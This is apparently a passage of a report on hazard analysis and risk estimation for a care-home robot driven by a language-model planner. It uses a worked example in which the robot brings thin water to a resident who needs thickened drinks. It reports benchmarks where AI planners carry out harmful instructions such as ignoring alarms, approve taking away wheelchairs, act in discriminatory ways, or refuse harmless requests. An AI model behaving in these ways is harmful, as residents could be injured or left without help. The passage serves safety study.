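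The MammoBot analysis produced a list of better requirements, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe. The team worked from a model of the procedure, rated severity by judgement and has not yet tested the changes in a clinic. The method also depended on a fixed procedure. The example robot's planner makes up a new sequence for each request, so its maker can't draw one flow diagram that covers everything. The maker could apply SHARD to each skill separately and use STPA for the planner's choices.

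### A worked example: water for the resident in room 12

The resident in room 12 has trouble swallowing, and her care plan requires mildly thick drinks. Her visiting daughter sees the robot in the corridor and asks it to take Mum some water. The robot collects a cup of water from the kitchen, drives to room 12 and hands it over.

Plain water is dangerous for this resident. According to Solent NHS Trust's *Recurrent coughing on food/fluids*, thickened fluids enter the throat slowly, which gives the path to the lungs time to close. Thin fluid can get into the lungs, and swallowing difficulties raise the risk of choking and pneumonia. Ray (2020), a speech and language therapist, lists five levels of thickness, from 0 (thin) to 4 (extremely thick), with mildly thick at Level 2. The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists, cited in *Care homes being urged to reduce choking deaths*, puts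 the share of people with dementia in care homes who have swallowing problems at 68%, though not all of them need thickened drinks.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the method into four steps: define the purpose, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people involved want to avoid. Two are enough here:

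- L1: A person is injured or becomes ill.
- L2: A resident loses privacy or dignity.

STPA uses the word "hazard" differently from ISO 14971. The Eclipse Foundation reproduces the definition from the method's handbook: a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. This is close to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation. The hazards here are:

- H1: A resident has a drink within reach that is thinner than her care plan allows (L1).
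- H2: A resident does not get enough to drink (L1).
- H3: The robot reveals a resident's health information to someone who should not have it (L2).

**The control diagram.** The analyst now draws everyone and everything that gives commands. A language-model agent can be one of the controllers, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out. Each row of this table is one link in the diagram:

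| Controller | Command | Goes to | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and language therapist | Sets the drink level in the care plan | Care staff | Staff reports of coughing or choking |
| Care staff | Send deliveries, stop the robot | Planner | Alerts, delivery records |
| Resident or visitor | Asks for something, says "stop" | Planner | The robot's speech and movement |
| Planner | Calls a skill | Skills | Success or failure, labels from the camera |
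| Skills | Drive the motors | Arm and wheels | Position and force |
| Model supplier | Releases a new version | Planner | Complaints, test results |

The supplier is in the diagram because its decisions can change how the planner behaves. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a version that also covers how developers build and train a model. The extended version identified more hazards but took longer.

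The diagram already shows a gap. The therapist's instruction reaches the care staff, but no link carries it to the planner.

**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, which Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists: a controller doesn't give it when safety requires it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the planner's command "hand over the drink", they are:

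| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner declines to bring a drink and nobody else brings one | H2 |
| Given | The planner hands thin water to a resident who needs Level 2 | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The planner hands over the drink before staff have thickened it | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The robot lets go before the resident has a firm grip, spills the drink and does not replace it | H2 |
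| Wrong duration | The robot keeps holding a visitor's water within the resident's reach | H1 |

Teams can easily overlook the top row because, once they have noticed the danger of thin water, the obvious solution is to stop the robot from bringing drinks. That could leave a resident thirsty.

**Causes in the planner's information.** Thomas notes that accidents often happen when a controller's picture of the process is wrong. The planner's picture consists of its instructions, the map, the camera's labels and the request. It could go wrong in several ways:

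- The planner has no access to care plans.
- It has the care plans but doesn't know who "Mum" is, or assumes that the person in room 12 is the usual resident.
- It has an old copy. Swallowing problems can change over time, as the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Thickened fluids supporting choice nutrition hydration and safety* warns.
- The camera labels the object "cup of water", which fits both plain and thickened water.
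- The planner has all the right information and doesn't use it.

The last cause means that connecting the planner to the care plan would not be enough. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 243 household tasks in a text-based simulator. The models received a complete description of each scene, with about 96 objects and 12 possible hazards on average. The best models recognised more than 90% of single unsafe actions. But when they had to write a whole plan, the best one completed the task safely 78% of the time and the others stayed below 65%. Newer models may do better, but this test had no missing information or camera errors.

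The models missed many of the hazards in Chang and colleagues' scenes, even though all of them were visible to the robot's main camera. In this case the danger isn't visible, so even a planner that detected everything in the image would make the same mistake if its only information came from the camera and the daughter.

**Safety constraints.** The analyst turns each unsafe control action and its causes into a rule that the whole system must keep:

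1. The robot must not hand a resident a drink, or put one within reach, unless the current care plan allows that thickness.
2. If the robot cannot confirm who the drink is for, what the plan allows or how thick the drink is, it must pass the request to staff.
3. When the robot declines to bring a drink, a member of staff must receive the request within five minutes.
4. A change to the care plan must take effect before the robot's next delivery.
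5. The robot must not tell a visitor about a resident's diet or diagnosis. It can say that it will ask a nurse.

The five-minute figure is invented, and a real team would set its own with nurses. A tester could check each of these rules. The intended use also changes, so that visitors can no longer order drinks for residents directly and the robot passes those requests to staff.

The daughter could still cause harm by asking for water for herself and giving it to her mother. A check of the resident's care plan would not catch this, because the robot would be serving a visitor. The maker could keep the robot from delivering drinks to that bedroom, or the home could make sure relatives know about the care plan. Staff are not a perfect safeguard either, as Griffin and co-authors found that care-home staff had limited knowledge of how to put safe feeding routines into practice.

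The rules also have to leave the resident some choice. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission tells providers not to limit a person's choices when that person starts thickened fluids, and to include water among the drinks they offer. So a blanket ban on bringing water to anyone with swallowing problems would be wrong.

### Why a list of failures would miss it

In room 12, as with the hot tea held over a sleeping resident, nothing broke and the planner chose suitable skills in a sensible order. An analyst could list every way each part could fail and still miss this event.

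An FMEA can include "planner ignores the resident's diet" as a failure mode, but the analyst has to think of diets first, and a list of parts gives no reason to. SHARD is more likely to uncover the problem, since applying the guide word "value" to a drink delivery could lead somebody to ask what a wrong drink would be. A nurse might spot the problem in seconds, so who takes part in the analysis probably matters as much as which method they use.

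The result then has to go into the ISO 14971 file in that standard's terms. The hazard is thin liquid, the hazardous situation is a resident who cannot swallow safely holding a cup of it, and the harm is choking or pneumonia.

### Harm without a collision

Hazard lists for robots tend to focus on moving parts. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tables, which put all non-physical harm in a single category, "annoyance". They argue that future analyses should grade such harm from mild annoyance to deep distress, since small upsets can add up. They also describe X-HAZOP, a group of methods that extends guide-word analysis to dignity, autonomy and bias. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a safety check for robot commands that includes a category for psychological hazards.

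The example robot could cause psychological harm by answering a question truthfully. If a resident with dementia asks where her husband is and the robot tells her that he died in 2019, she may feel she is learning of his death for the first time, and she may ask again the next day. A team using only guide words for motion would miss this hazard, but a carer would probably raise it within the first hour of a workshop.

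Discrimination can lead to physical harm. Qiu and colleagues report that care-robot users and professionals identified accents, noisy rooms and wake names as problems. They describe a study in which people with dementia found a robot harder to use than a smart speaker or a face on a tablet because they had to say the robot's name. In other trials, the software answered many of the things people said with only a stock reply because it had low confidence in its interpretation. If the example robot responds this way to a resident whose speech is slurred after a stroke, she gets fewer drinks and less help than her neighbours.

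The same weakness can lead to a missed emergency. Suppose she says that her chest hurts and the robot asks her to repeat the question. In STPA terms, the planner has failed to give the "alert staff" command when safety required it. An emergency can also arise during another task, such as when the robot is carrying tea to the lounge and passes someone lying on the floor. The analyst should therefore examine "alert staff" as carefully as any command that moves the arm, even though calling a nurse seems harmless.

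A robot with cameras, microphones and access to care plans can also expose private information. The MammoBot team chose heat sensors over ordinary cameras so the robot would not collect identifiable images. The example robot needs cameras to recognise objects, so its maker should at least decide when they are off and who can see the recordings. The third hazard in room 12 is a less obvious privacy problem, in which the robot reveals a medical condition by explaining why it won't bring water.

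Distress can damage health, so it can count as harm under ISO 14971, but an embarrassing disclosure might not unless it has further effects. STPA is more flexible because the team chooses which losses to consider. A maker can search for privacy violations and unequal treatment as well, then record which results belong in the ISO file. Data protection and equality laws may apply to the rest.

### Asking a language model for more hazards

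A workshop of nurses and engineers can examine perhaps a few dozen scenarios in a day, so using a language model to write hundreds more is attractive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGOS* that open-ended instructions make automation necessary, because conventional hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions.

Their system splits an instruction such as "deliver hot soup while a child is playing" into its main elements. It looks up the physical properties of each element in a set of expert-written rules, which link "child" to unpredictable movement and "delivery" to the need for stability. A language model then works out how up to three of these factors could combine to cause harm. For the soup, it found that an emergency stop to avoid the child could throw hot liquid over the child. The example robot poses the same hazard when it carries tea.

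Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Three reviewers with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler approaches. For finding rare hazards, ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for a plain request to the same model and 5.3 for a request to reason through the physics step by step. The reviewers found the step-by-step answers repetitive; one set about hot water mentioned slipping six times.

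A second language model rated the same sample of scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the people did, and it scored the step-by-step answers slightly above the others, although the people rated them lowest. A maker should therefore not let one model write the hazards and another approve them. The study did not measure how many hazards ARGOS missed, because the reviewers scored only what it produced. ARGOS would probably find the danger in room 12 only if an expert had already written a rule about swallowing.

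Researchers at two Fraunhofer institutes in Germany are similarly cautious. For *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering. They found that models can produce useful suggestions quickly, but tend to miss rare hazards, repeat themselves and make hidden assumptions. Few of the papers dealt with medical devices. The researchers want each suggestion linked to its evidence, and they want an expert to accept or reject it. They also warn that tests on published examples may overstate a model's ability if it saw those examples in training.

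Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a tool that works in stages. An engineer corrects the tool's description of the system before the tool suggests hazards, then reviews those hazards before the tool estimates their severity. This should make errors easier to catch, but the institute gives no figures for how many hazards the tool finds or misses.

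Language models seem better at filling in a structure than at designing one. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built the STPA tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). It gives every command four empty slots, one for each way the command can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping any of the four, though it can still fill a slot badly. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so a long list isn't necessarily thorough. The paper also describes the typical faults of such tools, including citing safety standards that don't exist and writing rules too vague to test.

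For the example robot, the team should write its own list of hazards before asking a language model for more, so that the model's suggestions don't narrow the team's thinking. It should use a different model from the one in the planner, which might miss the same hazards in the analysis as it does when planning. A nurse and an engineer should review the model's suggestions.

### When to stop searching

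Gangopadhyay and colleagues say the goal is better coverage, not proof that the list of hazards is complete. The maker still needs a stopping point and should set it before the search begins. Otherwise the search will probably end when the maker runs out of money or patience.

Part of the work can be finished. If the example robot has 12 skills, checking each one against four types of unsafe control action gives the team 48 slots to fill, compared with nearly three million possible six-step plans. The team can work through all 48 and write down a reason for any it leaves empty. It can also check that the list covers every relevant past incident and every line of the intended use, and that residents, relatives and night staff have had a chance to add to it.

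The contexts in which a command could be unsafe have no such limit. The team could collect real requests from a nursing home and review them in batches for kinds of hazardous situation not yet on the list, stopping when a batch of a chosen size turns up nothing new. By the 3/*n* rule, after 300 requests with no new hazard, the true share of requests that involve an unlisted one could still be as high as 1%, or 400 of the fleet's 40,000 commands a day. To bring that upper bound down to one a day, the team would have to review 120,000 requests without finding a new hazard.

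Few makers could afford to have nurses read 120,000 requests, so it makes sense to review the most requests where a mistake would be worst. The team might review thousands of requests that involve drinks or medicines but only a few hundred about cardigans and books. Because the team can't review everything, the intended use also requires the robot to pass anything outside its limits to staff. This gives some protection against hazards that nobody has thought of, but only when the request looks unusual, and the daughter's request for a cup of water did not look unusual.

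## Estimating risk when the robot's plans vary

ISO 14971 requires the maker to estimate the risk of each hazardous situation, because a list of hazards doesn't show which ones matter most. Severity is usually easier to judge than probability. A nurse can say how badly hot tea would burn an 85-year-old's skin, whichever language model the robot uses. The probability depends heavily on the model, and no data sheet gives how often a planner makes dangerous plans.

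### Multiplying the steps

ISO accepts many kinds of evidence for an estimate, including simulations, usability tests, field data from similar devices and expert opinion. The companion guidance is ISO/TR 24971, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) reproduces unchanged. It includes an example with a live wire. The insulation inside a device cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1). The user switches the device on (0.1) and then removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these four probabilities gives a one in 100,000 chance that the user is exposed to the live wire (P1). The probability that this exposure leads to harm (P2) is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death.

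The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, for example that cracked insulation doesn't make anyone more likely to take the cover off. This assumption becomes a problem later, when one language model checks another.

Makers usually sort the results into bands. The first two columns below show five example bands from the guidance, applied to single commands. The third shows what each band would mean for the example robots, which carry out 14.6 million commands a year.

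| Band | Probability of harm per command | Harms a year across 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more | 14,600 or more |
| Probable | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,460 to 14,600 |
| Occasional | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 146 to 1,460 |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | About 15 to 146 |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Fewer than 15 |

A hazard rated "improbable" could still injure someone every month, because the guidance lets the maker choose whether to estimate probability per use, per device, per hour or across a whole population. For a robot that takes 40 commands a day, harms per robot-year would be a less misleading measure than harms per command.

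### When nobody can estimate the probability

A gripper pad wears out at a fairly predictable rate, so an engineer can estimate how likely it is to fail. A design mistake, by contrast, stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers a failure. ISO/TR 24971 calls this a systematic fault and notes that experts have not agreed on a method for estimating its probability. It gives software failure as one example of a failure whose probability is hard to estimate. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* adds that software doesn't fail at random through wear and tear, and that makers will mostly need to judge its risks on severity alone.

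ISO requires makers to set criteria in the risk management plan for hazardous situations whose probability they cannot estimate, and to list the possible consequences of each one. Makers then try to prevent the situation or stop it from causing harm. If they can't, they try to make the harm less severe.

Judging a planner's hazards by severity alone stops the maker from dismissing a fatal mix-up of tablets by giving it a low probability without evidence. But it is a poor way to set priorities. Almost anything a robot does near frail people could end in a broken hip, so fetching a cardigan would rank alongside handing over medicines. The maker also can't use severity to show that a new check has helped, because preventing nine scalds out of ten doesn't make the remaining one less severe.

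Another option is to assume that the software fails. If a maker can estimate only one of P1 and P2, ISO/TR 24971 allows it to set the other to 1. This works well when the answer is clear either way. Suppose a wrong cardigan leads to an injury once in 100 million times. Even if the robots brought the wrong one on every command, the fleet would cause about one injury in seven years, and the maker could move on to the next hazard.

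For hot tea, setting P1 to 1 and P2 to 0.05 gives an absurdly high estimate of 2,000 people scalded a day across the fleet. The maker already knew it should reduce the risk, so it learns nothing new from this estimate.

According to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, the 2006 edition of the medical software standard IEC 62304 required makers to assume a 100% probability of failure if the software could cause a hazard. Some auditors applied this to every risk estimate. Since 2015, the standard has made clear that the assumption applies only when makers assign software to a safety class. The institute argues that the assumption makes no sense in a risk estimate because one successful test disproves it.

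It suggests instead that well-developed new software, tested with nearly complete code coverage, should fail in no more than one use in 100. That figure doesn't apply to a planner that uses a language model, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. A test can run every line of the program and still try only a tiny fraction of what the model might do.

In room 12, though, it is realistic to assume failure. When someone asks for water for a resident who needs thickened drinks, a robot whose planner has no access to care plans will nearly always bring thin water. The uncertainty is in how often people ask, which a maker could estimate by counting requests, without testing the planner. If each robot got two drink requests a day from visitors, and one in ten was for a resident with swallowing problems, the fleet would make about 200 hazardous deliveries a day.

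Many planner errors are less regular. Liu and colleagues' robot sometimes failed at a request that it usually carried out. For a fixed model and a fixed mix of requests, a planner has a failure rate that can be measured at least roughly. When an estimate is doubtful, ISO/TR 24971 allows the maker to use a broad range or show that the probability is no higher than a certain value.

### A worked calculation

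Suppose one command in 10,000 makes the example planner produce a hazardous plan of some kind. A separate check looks at each plan before the robot moves and misses one in ten of the hazardous ones. P1 is then one in 100,000. If P2 averages 0.05 across the different hazards, the probability of harm per command is

P = 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

At 40 commands a day, each robot carries out 14,600 commands a year, which gives 0.0073 harms per robot-year. A nursing home with one robot would expect to wait 137 years for an injury. The maker, with 1,000 robots in service, would expect 7.3 a year. (The earlier tea example happened to give the same total, but for a single hazard with no check.)

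All of these inputs are invented, and small changes matter a lot:

| Hazardous plans | Hazardous plans the check misses | Harms a year across 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 7.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Half | 36.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | All (no check) | 73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 365 |

The second row is the most worrying. A maker might test the check on 100 hazardous plans written by engineers, find that it misses ten, and record a miss rate of 10%. In use, however, the hazardous plans that the check receives will mostly be ones that the planner itself failed to recognise as dangerous. If the check is another language model working from the same label, "cup of water", it may make the same mistake and miss half of them. The correct figure to multiply by is the miss rate for the hazardous plans that this planner produces in use.

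Some evidence suggests that models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. In one group, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, though the other three variants caused few errors. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the wrong answers on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's errors had fallen on a random variant.

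The researchers chose questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had answered wrongly, so the overlap may be smaller on everyday requests. Even so, buying the check from a different supplier doesn't make it independent.

The average also doesn't show how the harms might be spread over time. All 1,000 robots use the same model, so they share its weaknesses. In a heatwave, when people in every home ask for more drinks, a year's worth of mistakes with drinks could happen in a week.

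### How many clean trials a claim needs

The figure of one hazardous plan in 10,000 has to come from somewhere, and testing is the obvious source. Suppose the true probability of a hazardous plan is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*, the upper 95% bound used earlier. To support a claim of at most one in 10,000, the maker therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a hazardous plan.

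One hazardous plan in those 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about one in 6,300. If the maker then fixed the problem, the other 29,999 trials could not count as clean trials of the fixed planner, because they tested the planner as it was before the fix. A planner that produces a hazardous plan only once in 100,000 commands, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26% chance of producing at least one in 30,000 trials.

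The Johner Institute suggests working backwards from the harm a maker is willing to accept. If the example maker accepted one harm a year across the fleet, and the check missed one hazardous plan in ten, the planner could produce at most one hazardous plan per 73,000 commands. To support that rate, the maker would need about 219,000 trials without a hazardous plan. If the check missed half of the hazardous plans, the maker would need about 1.1 million such trials.

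The planner is easy to run because it can work from written descriptions, without a robot. Judging whether each plan is hazardous takes more work. At a minute each, a person would need 500 hours to judge 30,000 plans. A language model could judge them instead, but if it recognised only half of the hazardous plans and flagged none of the 30,000, the result would support a claim no stronger than one hazardous plan in 5,000.

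The trials also have to match real use. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is for a drink for someone with swallowing problems. A random sample of 30,000 requests would contain about 30 of these. If all 30 went well, the upper bound for this kind of request would still be 10%. A planner could therefore pass the overall test and still be dangerous for residents with swallowing problems. The maker should sample extra requests of this kind and report their results separately. When it calculates an overall rate, it should weight these results by how often such requests occur in real use.

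### Repeats, rewordings and long conversations

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict another. The easiest ways to reach 30,000 trials all break this assumption.

A good model tends to get the same questions wrong every time. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of being right on a single try, a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times. Repeating a question therefore revealed almost nothing new. If a maker ran 300 requests 100 times each on a planner like this, the runs would be worth little more than 300 trials. If none failed, they would support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.01%. Repeats are more informative for a weaker model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had an 83.6% chance of being right at least once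 in four tries, but only a 52.6% chance of being right all four times.

Rewording each request is better. Across the 12 best models, the correlation between results on variants of the same question was only 0.09 to 0.20. There is a standard correction for trials that come in groups:

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With 300 requests in 100 wordings each and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth about 2,750, and a clean result supports a bound of roughly one in 900. The correction is only a rough guide when failures are very rare, and a planner's correlation might be quite different from that of a model answering picture questions.

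Rewordings are still worth testing. In most groups where those 12 models made any error, only one of the four variants caused it, so a test with one wording per request would often miss the wording that fails.

Risk is hardest to estimate for long conversations. If the planner mistakes one resident for another at nine in the morning, it may repeat the mistake in every request until lunch. A thousand conversations of 30 requests each are then closer to 1,000 trials than to 30,000. Starting a new conversation for every request avoids this problem but can miss safeguards that weaken over time, as with the talking teddy bear. It would be better to record whole days of requests and treat each day as one trial, although supporting a claim of one in 10,000 would then take much more testing.

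Single-try scores can be misleading. In the same study, the five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but the average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required all 16 answers to be correct across four tries at each of four variants. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Some of that fall comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. In a nursing home, most residents might never see a mistake, while one resident gets the wrong result every morning because the planner misinterprets their usual way of asking for tea. That resident would bear nearly all of the risk, even though the average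 error rate would be the same as if mistakes were spread evenly.

About 73% of the wrong answers to these questions came from misreading an image, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. A robot has to make similar judgements when it decides whether a cup is safely on the table. However, the questions are not robot tasks, and the researchers selected them because models found them hard.

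### A benchmark of harmful instructions

Robot benchmarks take less work than 30,000 trials, but they measure different things. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models as planners for a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a written description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical devices, along with 11 skills it could call. It then received 270 harmful instructions, each in a new session. The instructions were split evenly among nine categories, including delaying an emergency response, abusing patients and stealing supplies. One told the robot to ignore an alarm, and another told it to give a patient medicine labelled for someone else in the room.

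A simulated server confirmed each action, so the model could continue with its plan. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then checked the response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of instructions for which GPT-5.4 found at least one breach.

| Models | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| All 72 | Mean 54.4%, range 6.3% to 98.1% |
| 26 proprietary models | Median 23.7% |
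| 46 open-weight models | Median 72.8% |
| Claude family | Mean 13.5% |
| Gemini family | Mean 28.0% |
| GPT family | Mean 36.9% |
| Llama family | Mean 80.7% |

If the example robot's maker ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on local hardware, residents' data would stay in the building and a supplier couldn't change the planner overnight. But in this test, open-weight models were much more likely than proprietary ones to carry out a harmful instruction. Larger and more recent open-weight models did better than small, old ones, so an open-weight planner may still be workable.

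Models generally refused instructions to steal or vandalise more reliably than instructions to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the harm in theft or destruction is easier to recognise from the words alone, while an order to adjust a machine can look like a normal clinical request.

Extra medical training did not clearly help. The researchers compared 14 medical models with the general models their developers had started from. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates than the originals, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points could easily be chance. A reminder to behave responsibly also made only a small difference to the worst models.

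A planner that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero, so the researchers also rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and measured how often models refused the harmless versions. The average over-refusal rate was 11.9%, and 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless requests. Over-refusal and violation rates were not linked overall, but within the Claude and Gemini families, the models with the lowest violation rates tended to refuse more harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. In a care robot, over-refusal is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because a resident may go without a drink or help.

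The models date from January 2024 to April 2026, so the test does not cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer models generally had lower violation rates, so the overall average of 54.4% probably overstates the problem for a maker choosing among the best models in December 2026. However, few models reliably refused harmful instructions in Chang and colleagues' robot-arm test, which is the closest evidence on newer models and included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

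That test was about accidental danger in households, as are CAPSafe and two older benchmarks that Nakao and Takemoto mention, SafeAgentBench and EARBench. Accidental danger is probably more important to measure for the example robot, because it will get far more innocent requests than malicious ones.

### Why a violation rate is not a probability of harm

The violation rate of 23.7% was measured only on harmful instructions, and most commands in a nursing home are harmless, so it isn't the share of all commands on which the robot will harm someone. Suppose that one command in 10,000 resembles an instruction in the benchmark, or four a day across the fleet. A planner with the median proprietary rate would comply with about one of them a day, and one with the median open-weight rate would comply with about three. The share of harmful commands matters as much as the violation rate, and only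 records from real homes can supply it.

The calculation would also leave out most of the example robot's hazards. A planner could refuse all 270 harmful instructions and still bring thin water to the resident in room 12, because the request for it sounded reasonable.

A robot that follows an instruction doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. For example, showing a patient's records on the television counts as a violation but may cause no physical harm. The benchmark assumes that every skill works as intended and doesn't estimate P2. Its score also treats minor and serious violations alike.

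Some of the answers could change with context. One instruction is for the robot to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately. A doctor might be right to order this, but the same order would be alarming from a visitor. A real planner would need information about who was speaking, and the maker would have to test whether the planner used it.

The scoring has weaknesses that Nakao and Takemoto acknowledge. GPT models wrote most of the instructions, produced the harmless versions and graded the responses, so they may share biases. The researchers checked 45 of the more than 19,000 graded responses by hand. Each model was given each instruction only once, usually at the lowest randomness setting, so the results don't measure how much a planner's responses would vary from day to day.

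The benchmark is still useful for comparing models. If one candidate planner complies with 10% of harmful instructions and another with 80%, the maker has a good reason to prefer the first even before running its own tests. Nakao and Takemoto also present their results as relative differences, and they warn against treating even the best models as safe for autonomous work with patients.

### Different risks for different residents

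An average P1 can also hide discrimination. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested language models for this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They gave the models personal details such as gender, nationality or religion and asked for robot decisions on matters like facial expressions, how close to stand, and whom to help. According to a Carnegie Mellon University news article (Lindahl, 2025), every model they tested was prone to discriminate. One proposed that the robot show disgust on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

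The researchers also asked the models about harmful tasks, some based on FBI reports of technology-based abuse. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife.

The first version of this study dates from June 2024, so current models may do better. Calling a task "feasible" in a written answer is also not the same as carrying it out. But the mobility-aid result should still concern any maker of a care robot, because the request can sound ordinary. A cleaner might ask the example robot to move a walking frame out of the way while its owner is sitting down. If she then gets up without it, she could fall.

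A maker should calculate P1 separately for different groups, because an overall rate can hide a much higher risk to a small group. Suppose that 5% of residents have slurred speech after a stroke, and the planner makes ten times as many hazardous plans for each of them as for each other resident. The overall rate would be only 45% higher than if everyone had the lower rate, a difference that a small test could easily miss. But this 5% of residents would face about a third of all the hazardous plans.

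Lindahl reports that the researchers want independent safety certification before robots like these are used, with standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug. A certifier would face the same shortage of data as the maker and would at least need to ask for results by group.

### Choosing a method for each hazard

No single method suits every hazard on the example robot's list. The risk management file can use different methods for different hazards, as long as the maker explains the choice and sets the criteria in advance. The severity levels here follow the guidance's five-level example.

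| Hazardous situation | Worst likely severity | What the maker can find out | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident gets the wrong cardigan | Negligible | P2 is tiny | Set P1 to 1 and accept the risk |
| The robot holds hot tea over a sleeping resident | Serious | Trials can give an upper bound on P1 | Use the bound, not the best guess |
| A resident with swallowing problems gets thin water | Fatal | The planner lacks the care plan, so it will fail | Assume failure and count the requests |
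| A resident gets another person's tablets | Fatal | Too few trials involve similar names | Judge by severity |
| An outsider takes control of the fleet | Fatal | An attacker chooses when to act | Judge by severity |

The maker can change how it estimates risk as evidence comes in. If shadow trials produced several thousand medicine requests from residents with similar names, the maker could put an upper bound on the probability of a mix-up. It might then compare two designs numerically, while still requiring a control that works when the planner is wrong.

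## Choosing risk controls and testing them

After estimating the risks, the example robot's maker has to reduce those that fail its criteria. ISO 14971 ranks the ways to do this. The first choice is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, the second is a protective measure such as a guard or an alarm, and the last is information for safety, which means warnings, instructions and training. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (Van Vroonhoven, 2022) gives examples of each, such as surfaces without sharp edges, screens against radiation and labels that warn of high voltage. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires the same order for medical devices sold there.

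The order reflects what each kind of control depends on. A weak motor limits the robot's force whatever the planner outputs. A guard protects people until it breaks, and a warning works only if someone remembers it and acts on it.

| Level | For the robot's body | For the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Low force and speed, soft covers | Few skills, and none for acts the robot must never do |
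| Protective measures | A separate controller that stops the robot and limits its force | Checks of each plan; staff approval |
| Information for safety | Training in how to stop and move the robot | Warnings about what the planner doesn't know |

### Designing hazards out

Jacobs's *Safety requirements for industrial and service robots* describes Care-O-bot 3, a service robot that folds its arm behind its back and offers objects on a tray. If the example robot served tea this way, it could not hold a cup over a sleeping resident's lap, and the maker would not have to show that the planner can detect when someone is asleep. Residents who can't reach the tray would still need a person's help.

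Jacobs also describes Frida, a robot from the company ABB with motors too weak to harm anyone. The example robot needs a stronger arm if it has to lift a full water jug, so the maker could simply take the jug off the list of objects. Speed matters even more than weight in a collision, because the energy of a moving robot is

E = ½*mv*²

A 60 kg robot moving at one metre per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy, and halving its speed cuts that to 7.5 joules. But even a slow push can make a frail resident fall. Force limits for robots that work beside people are based partly on research into pain tolerance, and a force that a factory worker barely notices might injure someone with brittle bones.

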